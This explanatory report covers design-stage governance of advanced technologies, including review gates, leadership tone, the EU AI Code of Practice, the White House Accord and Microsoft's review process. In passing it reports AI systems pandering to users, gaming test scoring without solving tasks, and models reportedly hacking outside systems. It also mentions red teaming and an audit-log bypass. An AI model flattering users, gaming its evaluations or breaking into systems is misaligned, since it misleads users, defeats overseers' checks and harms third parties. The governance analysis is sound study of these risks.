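# Design-stage governance of generative AI, synthetic biology and quantum computing: leadership, interdisciplinary review teams and the evidence that they work

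## What does it mean to govern a technology at the design stage, and why start there?

Design-stage governance means reviewing a technology's risks while its makers are still deciding what to build. Before a company trains a model or engineers a microbe, its reviewers ask what it is for, what will go into it and what it must never be able to do, and someone has the power to change or stop the plan. Advocates usually add that senior leaders have to back the review and that the reviewers should come from several fields (engineering, security, law, biology, social science), because no one profession sees every way a product can do harm.

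Discussions of design-stage governance most often concern generative AI, synthetic biology and quantum computing. These technologies have little in common technically, but in each, a few early choices determine much of the later risk.

Generative AI systems produce text, images or computer code after training on very large collections of examples. The early choices are the training data and the objective, which is what the training process rewards. The data determines much of what a model knows, including harmful knowledge. The objective shapes how the model behaves, sometimes in ways nobody wanted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot rewarded for pleasing users can learn to pander to their opinions, and links that kind of behaviour to mental health crises among users.

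In synthetic biology, scientists design or modify organisms to make a drug, a material or a food ingredient. The early choices are the organism and the construct, the stretch of DNA that gives the organism its new function. The choice of organism matters because a hardy soil bacterium may survive and spread if it gets out, while a weakened laboratory strain carrying the same DNA dies outside the flask. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, lists unintended ecological effects from released organisms among the field's risks, along with misuse as DNA synthesis and automated laboratory tools reach more people.

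Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and for certain problems they need far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. The hardware is fairly general, so much of the risk depends on the intended application and on what the company publishes. Simulating a molecule for battery research is harmless, but a large enough quantum computer could also factor very large numbers efficiently, as the mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994, and so break RSA, a widely used encryption method. A team that finds a more efficient way to do the factoring has to decide whom to tell and when before it publishes, because publication can't be undone.

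### Stages and gates

The design stage is the period before anyone builds or trains the system, organism or machine, when its purpose, inputs and limits can still be chosen. A project can return to this stage, as when a developer retrains a model on new data or gives an existing model access to customers' bank accounts.

A gate is a set point in development that a project may pass only after someone has made and recorded a decision. Product managers have worked this way for decades. Cooper's *The Stage‐Gate Idea to Launch System* describes a series of stages, typically five, each preceded by a gate where managers check quality and decide whether to fund the project further or kill it. Stage-Gate, the company behind the commercial version, also lets managers put a project on hold or "recycle" it, which means sending the team back to do more work. The company's six standard criteria are strategic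 fit, competitive advantage, market attractiveness, technical feasibility, fit with the firm's core competencies, and financial reward against risk. They don't include harm to people outside the company, so a firm that already runs gates has a good place for a safety review but may not have one.

*Accelerating product developments via phase-gate processes* reports that many managers who tried phase gates were disappointed, and that their complaints included higher administrative overhead.

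In software, some gates run automatically. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) proposes checks inside the pipeline that builds, tests and deploys an AI system. The result of each check determines whether a new version goes forward, rolls back or runs at reduced capacity, and the logs also serve as audit records. The paper argues that many ethical failures in AI happen even though everyone knows the principle, because nothing stops the harmful version from advancing. That seems right, but an automated check can only measure what it was designed to measure. People still have to decide whether the system should exist, because that decision can't be automated.

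They should also write the answer down before acting on it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record of who supplied the evidence, who challenged the plan, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. It warns in particular that a company can log an objection after the fact, so that the file shows somebody objected but not that the objection could have changed nothing.

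Release testing happens later than design-stage governance and covers less. Rosenbacke and colleagues call release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. The earlier ones include mundane choices such as which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run, and which incidents to class as minor. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification was a good one. Testing a finished product is mostly verification, so a model that perfectly meets a bad specification will pass. A model may also pass by exploiting how it is scored. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI system that worked out how its programming tasks were scored and found solutions that satisfied the tests without solving the problems.

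Their companion guidance on AI agents (AI systems that take actions as well as producing text) shows how they separate design from later stages. It places giving an agent only the access its task requires under design and development, and attacking the finished agent to see whether it holds up under testing and deployment.

Outside regulation differs from internal review in who decides. A regulator can bind every firm in its territory and punish those that disobey, while a company's own reviewers lack that power but see the plans long before any outsider does. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments can regulate only within their borders, and that independent evaluators of the most advanced AI can examine it and issue warnings but have no authority to stop anything. Internal review and outside regulation also overlap. For example, a biosafety committee, which approves work with engineered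 organisms before it starts, sits inside the institution but often exists because outside rules require it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Early choices matter a great deal, but a company may need more than one thorough review at the start. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society, gave the best-known reason to doubt that a single review is enough in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

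Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know the harm is coming and can change the technology in time. These two conditions are seldom met together. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later anyone could see the damage, but by then, in his words, "control has become costly and slow". Other technologies had grown up around the car, so changing it meant changing them too. People also had a stake in it, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on Collingridge's dilemma, stresses the groups that gather around a technology and have an interest in keeping it as it is.

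Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to escape the dilemma of control by forecasting better. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake costs little, and they can undo it fast. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists several practical preferences he drew from this, including low fixed costs, several open options, and many small units instead of a few enormous ones. It also stresses that he saw debate about a technology as a continuing process and wanted scrutiny to go on after the technology had become entrenched.

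Reviewers know least at the start of a project, but by the time they know most, just before release, they can change little because the money has been spent and customers are waiting. Repeated review gates let a company commit a little, learn something and decide again, instead of relying on a single decision at either point.

Because of the dilemma, reviewers at the first gate probably can't forecast the harm, so they should ask how soon anyone would notice a mistake and what undoing it would take. The answers vary a great deal within a single project, and the steps that nobody can reverse are the ones that most need review beforehand. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Similarly, an organism is much easier to contain in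 a sealed fermenter than in a field.

Croy did not accept all of this. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend. If engineers in 1908 couldn't foresee air pollution, they couldn't have priced a system to monitor it either, so the advice to choose the most correctable path wouldn't have helped them calculate how much to spend. Croy also thought that under time pressure, as in the search for an AIDS treatment, the less flexible path could be more reasonable. He responded to the problem by arguing that ignorance is not total. An electric car in 1990 was new, but people could predict its effects far better than anyone could have predicted the petrol car's in 1908.

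This objection is a good one against Collingridge's general preference for flexibility. It is weaker against gates, because reviewers at each gate can use whatever the project has taught them so far. Even so, nobody can work out at the outset how many gates are worth having. The three technologies are also at different points on Croy's scale. Quantum computing is close to the reverse of the 1908 car, because cryptographers understood its main danger decades before anyone had a machine that came near to causing it.

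Competition makes this harder. Collingridge expected rivalry between firms or countries to narrow the options until everyone was racing to improve the same design. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies his work to AI, points out that he still didn't regard the dilemma as insurmountable.

### Do late changes really cost more?

Advocates of early review often cite a figure from software engineering, that a mistake costs a hundred times more to fix late than early. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, put it first on their list, saying that a fix after delivery is "often" a hundred times as expensive as one made during requirements and design. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, cites a range of 50 to 200 times. The usual explanation is that one wrong sentence in a specification can turn into hundreds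 of lines of code, dozens of tests and pages of documentation that somebody then has to redo.

Boehm and Basili added the word "often" for the 2001 version because the ratio seemed closer to five to one for small, noncritical systems, and good architecture could lower it even for large critical ones.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, went looking for the evidence and found very little. Nearly every citation led back to one 1981 book by Boehm, which drew on data from large systems of the 1970s. Some of the later figures had no data behind them at all. A NASA paper by Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, listed nine figures from earlier sources, and Menzies and colleagues found that only one rested on real projects. Several of the rest were fictitious examples. (This is a complaint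 about the NASA paper's background table. Stecklein and colleagues also made their own estimates, by three methods, for systems such as large spacecraft and military aircraft.)

Then Menzies and colleagues ran a test. They took 171 commercial software projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged each defect, the phase that introduced it, the phase that removed it and the time they spent. If the common belief were true, the time per defect should climb steeply with delay. It didn't. For errors in the requirements, the two sets of results look like this:

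| Phase in which the team removes the error | NASA estimate, relative cost | 171 projects, median minutes per defect |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 12–13 |
| Design | 3–8 | 9–10 |
| Building or coding | 7–16 | 10–13 |
| Integration and system testing | 21–78 | 24–33 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 | no data |

In the 171 projects, the only statistically significant rise between phases was for errors from the planning phase, which took three times as long to fix in unit testing as in an early review.

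Menzies and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. The typical project had about six people and lasted two months. The data stop at delivery, so they can't be used to check the row of the table with the most alarming NASA figures. They also did not separate serious defects from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple documentation changes. Finally, they set a high bar for statistical significance. Requirements errors took about two and a half times as long to fix at integration testing, but fix times varied so much that the difference was not significant by that standard.

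The way these teams worked limits how far the finding applies. All of them used the Team Software Process, which requires a personal review and a group inspection after each main step, and they removed 44 per cent of their defects before coding began. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that promotes the method. These projects already had something like repeated gates, so perhaps late fixes took little effort because the teams had already done so much checking. Menzies and colleagues allow that modern development processes may have reduced the effect, and that it may survive in very large or safety-critical systems, but they can't test either possibility with their data.

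So the hundredfold figure is a poor basis for design-stage review. It may hold for a spacecraft, but it isn't a reliable guide for a small software product. It also concerns bugs, so it isn't direct evidence about choosing the wrong purpose.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides some closer evidence for generative AI. The researchers trained several language models from scratch and removed text on dual-use biology (knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons) from the training data of some of them. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier rechecked some of these. The filtering used less than one per cent of the computing needed for training. The researchers then tried to restore the dangerous knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models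 with safeguards added after training, and showed no loss of unrelated ability. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool, but for this kind of risk the early choice gave protection that the later safeguards tested did not match.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found more mixed evidence for starting early in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models that differed only in what the data contained about AI, then gave each one scenarios with a well-behaved and a badly behaved option. The ordinary model chose badly 45 per cent of the time. Adding documents about AI systems behaving well, about one per cent of the data, cut that to 9 per cent, and most of the advantage survived the later training that developers use to make a model safe and helpful. But adding the documents only in the last tenth of the base training gave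 most of the benefit, so a developer could improve an existing model without starting again.

Both studies used small models by current standards, so the exact numbers may not hold for larger ones. Still, they suggest that how early developers need to act depends on the risk. Dangerous knowledge seems hard to remove from a model once it is in, but a tendency to behave badly may be correctable quite late. Reviewers need to know which kind of choice they are facing, and that takes somebody who understands the technology as well as somebody who understands the harm.

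Governing a technology at the design stage also takes a company that will listen. This raises the questions of how leaders make a review count through what they say, reward, fund and tolerate, what a review team does with a project, and whether leaders or review teams change what the company builds. The last question is the hardest to answer because a plan that a company drops at the design stage rarely leaves a public trace.

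## What is tone from the top, and does it change how people behave?

Tone from the top is what an organisation's leaders say, reward, fund and tolerate, as its staff perceive it. Perception matters because staff judge leaders' priorities by their actions as well as their speeches. If the chief executive praises safety every month, but an engineer is promoted for shipping a product over the reviewers' objections, most of the other engineers will conclude that shipping matters more.

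Governments now expect the leaders of AI companies to set the right tone, in rules that borrow heavily from accounting and banking. People in those fields have been concerned with tone from the top for about forty years. They have produced a lot of sensible advice, but less evidence that following it changes how people behave.

### From company accounts to AI

In 1985 a commission sponsored by five American accounting bodies began to study why companies publish fraudulent accounts. Its chairman was James Treadway, a former member of the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Treadway Commission's *Report of the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (1987) put "the tone at the top" first among its recommendations to companies. The commissioners argued that the culture top managers create around financial reporting matters more than anything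 else to whether the figures are honest. They thought fraud was more likely under lax leaders, even at a company with impressive written rules.

They had studied 119 fraud cases that the SEC brought between 1981 and 1986, and found that managers had repeatedly overridden the companies' accounting controls. The controls mostly governed routine work by junior staff, such as comparing documents and counting stock. They did little to stop a senior manager who told those staff to do something else, and they didn't cover the estimates and judgements that managers made themselves.

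Every case in that study came from a company the SEC had already pursued, so it can't show how often honest companies have lax leaders too. The commissioners also admitted they had no way to estimate undetected fraud. The study is good evidence that bad leaders can defeat a control system, but much weaker evidence that good leaders make one work. Design review has the same weakness, because a review that can stop a project team can't stop an executive who has the power to change it.

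The commissioners also asked their five sponsors to write joint guidance on internal control. The sponsors, who work together as the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), published a framework in 1992 and a new version in 2013. The 2013 version makes the board and senior managers responsible for setting the tone, which should be accompanied by a commitment to integrity, a board independent of management, clear reporting lines, competent staff, and individuals who are accountable for their part in the controls. So tone had come to cover how a company organises itself as well as the attitude of its leaders.

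COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the framework to generative AI, mostly for companies that use it in finance, compliance and operations. COSO wants each AI tool to have a named owner with the authority to change it and responsibility for its results. It also wants performance objectives to reflect more than how widely staff adopt the technology. But it says only that the objectives "may" include safety, so the manager who writes them can leave safety out.

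Banking supervisors had taken up the idea in the meantime. The Financial Stability Board's *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013), a consultation draft from the body that coordinates financial regulators internationally, lists four indicators of a sound risk culture, starting with tone from the top. The others are accountability, incentives and "effective challenge", which means that staff can question decisions and test current practice. The draft gives supervisors fairly specific things to look for, such as how quickly managers fix problems that internal auditors raise and whether anyone challenges unusually profitable parts of the business.

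When the Financial Stability Board (2014) announced the final guidance, it called weaknesses in risk culture "a root cause" of the global financial crisis. This was the judgement of supervisors, who based the guidance on their own experience and on discussions with people in the industry.

### What the EU asks of AI developers

The European Union's AI Act obliges companies that supply the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is vague about how to do this. Independent experts therefore wrote a Code of Practice, which appeared on 10 July 2025. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*), and companies that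 sign it can show that they comply with the Act by following it.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its Commitment 8 covers who is responsible for risk inside the company, what resources they get, and culture. The commitment has three parts, called Measures.

Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities:

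| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising the company's whole process for assessing and reducing risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or an independent council |
| Ownership | Managing the risks that come from the company's models, and responding to serious incidents | The executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product |
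| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, watching how well they manage, and carrying out risk assessments | Another executive, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Checking that the process is adequate and reporting on it to the board or an independent council | The head of internal audit, with outside assessors where appropriate |

The head of research or product owns the risk, so that the person who makes the risky decisions can't treat it as somebody else's problem. That person also has a launch to deliver, so the monitoring goes to a different executive, who must not also run research or product. This separation is probably the most useful part of Commitment 8 for design-stage review, because the person judging a plan isn't the person who wants it to go ahead.

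Small and medium-sized companies don't have to separate the two jobs. Regulators will presume that a larger company has met Measure 8.1 if it separates them and meets certain other conditions, but it could propose another arrangement and try to defend it. Even when the jobs are separate, the two executives may well answer to the same chief executive, who can settle any dispute between them in favour of the launch.

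None of the four responsibilities includes an explicit power to stop a project. Elsewhere in the chapter, companies agree to release a model only when its systemic risks are acceptable, and to define "acceptable" beforehand. CSET observes that each company sets its own acceptable level of risk.

Measure 8.2 covers four kinds of resource: people, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. Access matters a great deal at the design stage, because reviewers need to see a plan before the engineers settle it. Computing power matters because testing a model takes scarce chips that other teams also want. The Code requires the amounts to be "appropriate" to the risk but sets no figure or ratio.

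Measure 8.3 asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. It gives seven indicators, which refer several times to the company's safety framework, the rules a developer publishes to link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards required:

1. Leaders set the tone from the top, for instance by explaining the framework clearly to staff.
2. Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
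3. Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risk have enough independence to do it without bias.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the framework.
5. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts properly on what they report.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
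7. The company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe it.

The first three closely resemble the Financial Stability Board's list, with accountability moved into Measure 8.1. Oddly, the example the drafters chose for tone is the easiest one for a company to satisfy, since leaders could explain the framework in a single all-staff meeting. Anonymous surveys are a better test, because a company can repeat them and compare the answers from year to year. Counts of internal reports are harder to interpret, because a lack of reports could mean that staff have nothing to report or that they're afraid to report it.

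The seventh indicator also leaves a gap in early review, because it protects people who go to the authorities. An engineer who objects to a plan at the design stage usually has nothing to take to a regulator yet, so they object to a manager and have to rely on the looser wording about challenge and reporting channels. The Treadway Commission was firmer in 1987, when it wanted companies to guarantee no reprisals against anyone who used an internal complaints procedure.

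Enforcement is weakest where the Code deals with culture. Companies must promote a healthy risk culture, but Samwald and colleagues call all seven indicators of it "examples", so no single indicator is compulsory and no survey score counts as a fail. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, receives each company's full framework, including who holds which responsibility, and can ask for records of key decisions. It can therefore check how responsibilities are assigned much more easily than it can check culture. The public sees even less, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only in some circumstances.

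Companies can also decline to sign, but they still have to comply with the AI Act and can choose another way of showing that they do. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, and says xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Nvidia aren't on the list.

### What the White House Accord asks

Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, along with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI in general.) Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control in the accord. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, and make sure models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring and other controls work and that someone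 fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also check the controls. An independent committee of the board should oversee all of this and receive the reports.

The Accord is stricter than the EU Code on outside audits. Every signatory is supposed to have an outside auditor, whereas signatories of the Code need outside assurance only "as appropriate". But the Accord covers much less in other ways. Its four layers leave out budgets, pay and protection for staff who object. Its monitoring also starts with training, so it misses the earlier choice of purpose, data and objective, which a design-stage review would examine.

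On 3 December 2026 the six companies agreed dates with the administration. (SpaceX, which owns xAI, now appears in its place.) Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
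| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and check that the company is keeping to the Accord |

The sequence is a little strange, since a company could hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor is supposed to check. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The wording on boards is even softer. According to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet.

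No regulator enforces these commitments. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the Accord is not a law and neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". A company that misses a deadline faces only embarrassment. That could still have some effect while six rivals are watching one another, and the signatories left open the possibility of later laws.

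### Tone as something an auditor can check

An auditor can't inspect an attitude, but leaders reveal their priorities through acts that leave records. Five seem especially informative.

A review team's budget is best judged against the amount of work it has to review. If a company doubles its engineering staff and leaves the review team at six people, it roughly halves the review each project gets without announcing anything. An auditor can ask how much computing time the reviewers requested, how much they got, and when they first saw each plan.

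The head of product's written objectives will show whether launch dates and failed reviews affect their bonus. It also helps to know what happened to the last manager who bypassed a review gate. COSO's guidance on generative AI recommends clear consequences for misuse and negligent oversight, but staff will judge how serious leaders are by whether anyone has faced those consequences.

The main facts about reporting lines are who appoints the head of review, who can dismiss them, and whether they can speak to the board without the chief executive present. The EU Code comes closest to covering these through assurance, because whoever checks the process reports to the board or another independent body. It doesn't guarantee the same reporting line to the executive who does the monitoring.

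Most companies can produce a policy that protects dissent, so a better test is to check where everyone who formally objected to a project is a year later. If most of them have left or moved sideways, their colleagues will have noticed. The numbers will usually be small, so this is a reason to ask questions more than proof.

**Accepting a delay** is the hardest act to fake, since the leader has to give something up. If a company keeps the kind of decision record that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, an auditor can see how often reviews delayed projects, for how long, and who agreed to wait. A record with no delays may mean that every plan was sound, or that reviewers had learned not to ask for delays.

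A recent example from OpenAI shows how hard it can be to interpret a single act. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This could be seen as a leader giving something up for safety, but a delayed share sale doesn't hold back any product, and Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. On the day of the Accord, the company unveiled a range of new products, and the *New York Times* reported that its executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI's staff know about all of these things, and the company's tone is the message they take from them as a whole.

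Any of these acts can be done for show once a company knows that somebody is counting them. A leader who wants to look cautious can accept a two-day delay on a project that was already running late. That is a reason to look at several acts over a few years.

### Does it change behaviour?

The best-known study, *The Value of Corporate Values* by Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, compares the values that large US companies advertised on their websites with those their staff held. An early draft (2011) reported that 85 per cent of the companies posted some values, most often innovation and integrity. The advertised values had no correlation with those that employees shared, or even with those of the managers. This kind of gap between formal policy and actual practice is usually called decoupling.

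The published version, *The value of corporate culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015), examines company performance. Proclaimed values again appeared irrelevant, but companies whose employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical performed better.

The data on employees' views came from surveys by the Great Place to Work Initiative. Klein, in a 2013 commentary on the working paper (*Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture*), explains that the researchers controlled for how each company was governed and tried to remove the halo effect, the tendency to think well of people who run a successful company. But the data are cross-sectional, meaning they compare different companies and don't follow the same ones as their leaders change. Klein concludes that nobody can tell from them whether a strong culture produces good results or good results produce a strong culture.

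A bigger problem for design-stage review is that the study's outcome measure is company performance. A company can be honest with its staff, do very well, and still build something that harms people outside it, so the study doesn't show that trusted leaders make engineers more careful. It does show fairly convincingly that an outsider can learn almost nothing about a company from its published list of values. That counts against tone from the top when leaders only announce principles and explain the framework. It also supports the EU drafters' idea of asking staff anonymously what they think.

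Guiso and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies were less able to sustain integrity as a value. If that holds for AI developers, a stock market listing is a risk to tone, and Altman's reason for waiting to list makes some sense. The study also found that traditional measures of corporate governance made little difference. This is mildly discouraging for the Accord, which relies on a board committee, although a committee with one defined job may do better than good governance in general.

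There is also some experimental evidence on codes of conduct, the Treadway Commission's most concrete proposal for setting the tone. *What's wrong with the treadway commission report* (1996) presents experiments in which fraudulent reporting was common. Participants' personal values made no significant difference to it, and neither did a code of conduct or the two combined. The commissioners might fairly reply that they never expected a code to work without leaders who lived by it. But then nearly all of any effect would have to come from the leaders' own conduct, which is much harder to test in a laboratory.

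None of these studies separates senior leaders from direct supervisors. The survey evidence concerns top managers, but employees who trust their own manager may extend that trust to executives they have never met. The Financial Stability Board, without offering data, called the right tone at the top necessary for sound risk management but "far from sufficient", and said that lasting change also depends on the tone "in the middle".

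An engineer might assume that a manager won't delay the project over one unchecked dataset and so never mention it, and neither the chief executive nor the review team will find out. Supervisors ought to have the most influence over small choices like this, because they are the ones who will be pleased or annoyed. Senior leaders influence these choices indirectly, through the deadlines, budgets and bonuses that supervisors have to work with. Even a supervisor who wants to be careful will find it difficult to reward anyone for slowing down when the deadline is impossible.

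To separate the influence of supervisors from that of senior leaders, researchers would need to change what supervisors say and reward in some teams but not in others under the same leaders, then count something observable, such as how often staff carry out a required check. If the teams then behaved differently, the supervisors would be the cause. If the improvement faded when deadlines tightened, that would point to the influence of the people who set the deadlines.

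A company can get a rough answer by asking staff the same questions about the chief executive and their direct manager in an anonymous survey. If teams give very different answers about whether it's safe to raise a concern, they are probably describing their managers, since they all have the same chief executive.

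## What does an interdisciplinary review team do?

An interdisciplinary review team is a standing group of people from several fields who examine projects for risk. The team collects the facts about a project, works out whom the project could hurt, arranges tests and sets conditions for the project team to meet. It then either approves the project or passes it to somebody who can approve it.

Few companies publish much about this work. Microsoft has described its own process in some detail, including how individual products went through it.

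### One product's route through review

Radiologists end a scan report with a short "impression" that summarises the important findings for the doctors who will treat the patient. Microsoft's Smart Impression feature uses a language model to draft this part. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the feature's review.

Review starts with an intake form. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), employees now answer a few factual questions about what they are building, and software uses the answers to determine which requirements apply. Factual questions are a sensible choice because a product team that rates its own risk has a reason to rate it low, while it is harder to misreport whether a product will influence a patient's treatment.

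The form makes it possible to sort projects by how closely they need to be reviewed. Microsoft sends a project to its Sensitive Uses team if foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Smart Impression qualified because it uses generative AI to support decisions in healthcare.

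Some cases need a person to investigate. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a proposal to use facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they move around inside. Microsoft says that in such cases a "Responsible AI Champ" (an employee who helps colleagues apply the company's AI rules) gathers the facts and looks for guidance from similar past cases. If there is none, or the case needs more expertise, the champ refers the case to a specialist working group. Relying on past cases saves a lot of time, but a bad decision can affect every similar project that follows.

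The team next maps who could be harmed and how. With Smart Impression, one key risk was "ungrounded" text, meaning a draft that doesn't match the radiologist's findings. The radiologist sees the mistake first, but the patient is harmed if it gets through and another doctor acts on it. A good map also lists the kinds of mistake, such as adding a finding that isn't in the report or leaving out where in the body a finding is, because a test that catches one could easily miss the other.

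An answer can also do harm without containing an error. Copilot Health answers questions using people's health records and data from their wearable devices, and its reviewers worried that users might leave out something important. For example, someone might ask about a sore calf without mentioning a recent long-haul flight, and the two together can point to a blood clot. The product team therefore designed the service to ask follow-up questions.

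Then people try to make the product fail. For each release of Smart Impression, the team ran automated checks and had practising radiologists compare its drafts with the reports. Such tests are meant to find unintentional mistakes, while adversarial testing, often called red teaming, shows what can happen when someone misuses the product on purpose. Before Microsoft released Copilot Voice, which holds spoken conversations, red teams from inside and outside the company attacked the underlying model and the finished application, with and without its extra safeguards. One danger was that it might imitate a real person's voice, so the product team added a check that blocks any speech too different from the voices a user can select.

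The review of Smart Impression resulted in several conditions. The feature stays off until a radiologist asks for a draft. A message then warns that AI wrote the text, and the draft can't go into a patient's record until the radiologist has reviewed and approved it. Radiologists can report problems from inside the tool, and customers receive documentation that explains its limits.

The radiologist's signature is probably the most important condition, but also the hardest to check. Microsoft reports that by the end of the public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with only minor edits. Good drafts could explain these figures, but they would look much the same if tired radiologists had started approving drafts without reading them closely. Someone would have to recheck a sample of the accepted drafts to tell which was happening.

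Somebody also has to sign off the release. If the reviewers and the product team can't agree, they have to escalate the dispute to a person with authority over both. The most senior management body in Microsoft's programme is its Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president and chief technology officer. It holds oversight meetings every quarter, so a dispute over a launch next week would need a faster route.

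The last step is to review the product again after launch. Microsoft first gave Smart Impression to just over 100 radiologists, who used it on 40,000 reports, and then improved the model using their feedback. Under an earlier version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, teams had to recheck every system against the sensitive categories at least once a year, because a product can become sensitive as people find new uses for it. Other problems emerge only once outsiders have access to the product. For example, external researchers discovered that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the standard audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence that anyone had harmed customers this way, and fixed the fault.

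### How many projects should get a full review?

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, compared with more than 1,300 cases in 2024. That's about ten every working day, so most of them presumably get a fairly light check. Over the same twelve months, the Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has processed since 2019. More than 30 per cent involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30 per cent were systems built for particular customers.

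Microsoft describes these as pre-release reviews, so the totals don't show how many happened early enough to change a product's purpose or basic design. They also don't show how many cases ended in refusal. Microsoft does sometimes refuse. It turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

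With so many projects, a great deal depends on the screen that picks out the serious ones. An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a company receives 400 proposals a year, of which 20 are truly high-risk, and a full review takes 40 hours. It can choose between two screens:

| | Narrow screen | Wide screen |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk proposals caught | 16 of 20 (80%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| High-risk proposals missed | 4 | 1 |
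| Other proposals wrongly flagged | 38 of 380 (10%) | 95 of 380 (25%) |
| Full reviews needed | 54 | 114 |
| Hours of review | 2,160 | 4,560 |

The wide screen finds three more high-risk projects and takes 2,400 more hours, or 800 hours for each. That time is well spent if one of the projects would have helped somebody make a pathogen more dangerous, but hard to justify if the worst outcome is a chatbot being rude to users.

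The company also has to pay for those hours. If it adopts the wide screen but keeps the team the same size, it would catch more high-risk projects, but each project would get about 19 hours of review instead of 40.

A real company also wouldn't know that there are 20 high-risk proposals, because it sees only the ones its screen flags. It could check a random tenth of the 346 proposals that the narrow screen cleared, but it would have about a two-in-three chance of missing all four high-risk ones. A better check might be to look at what teams wrote on the form for products that caused trouble after launch.

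### Setting up a team

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the task into five choices: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. The paper is about companies that develop the most advanced AI, and several of its examples are panels of outsiders, but an internal review team involves the same choices.

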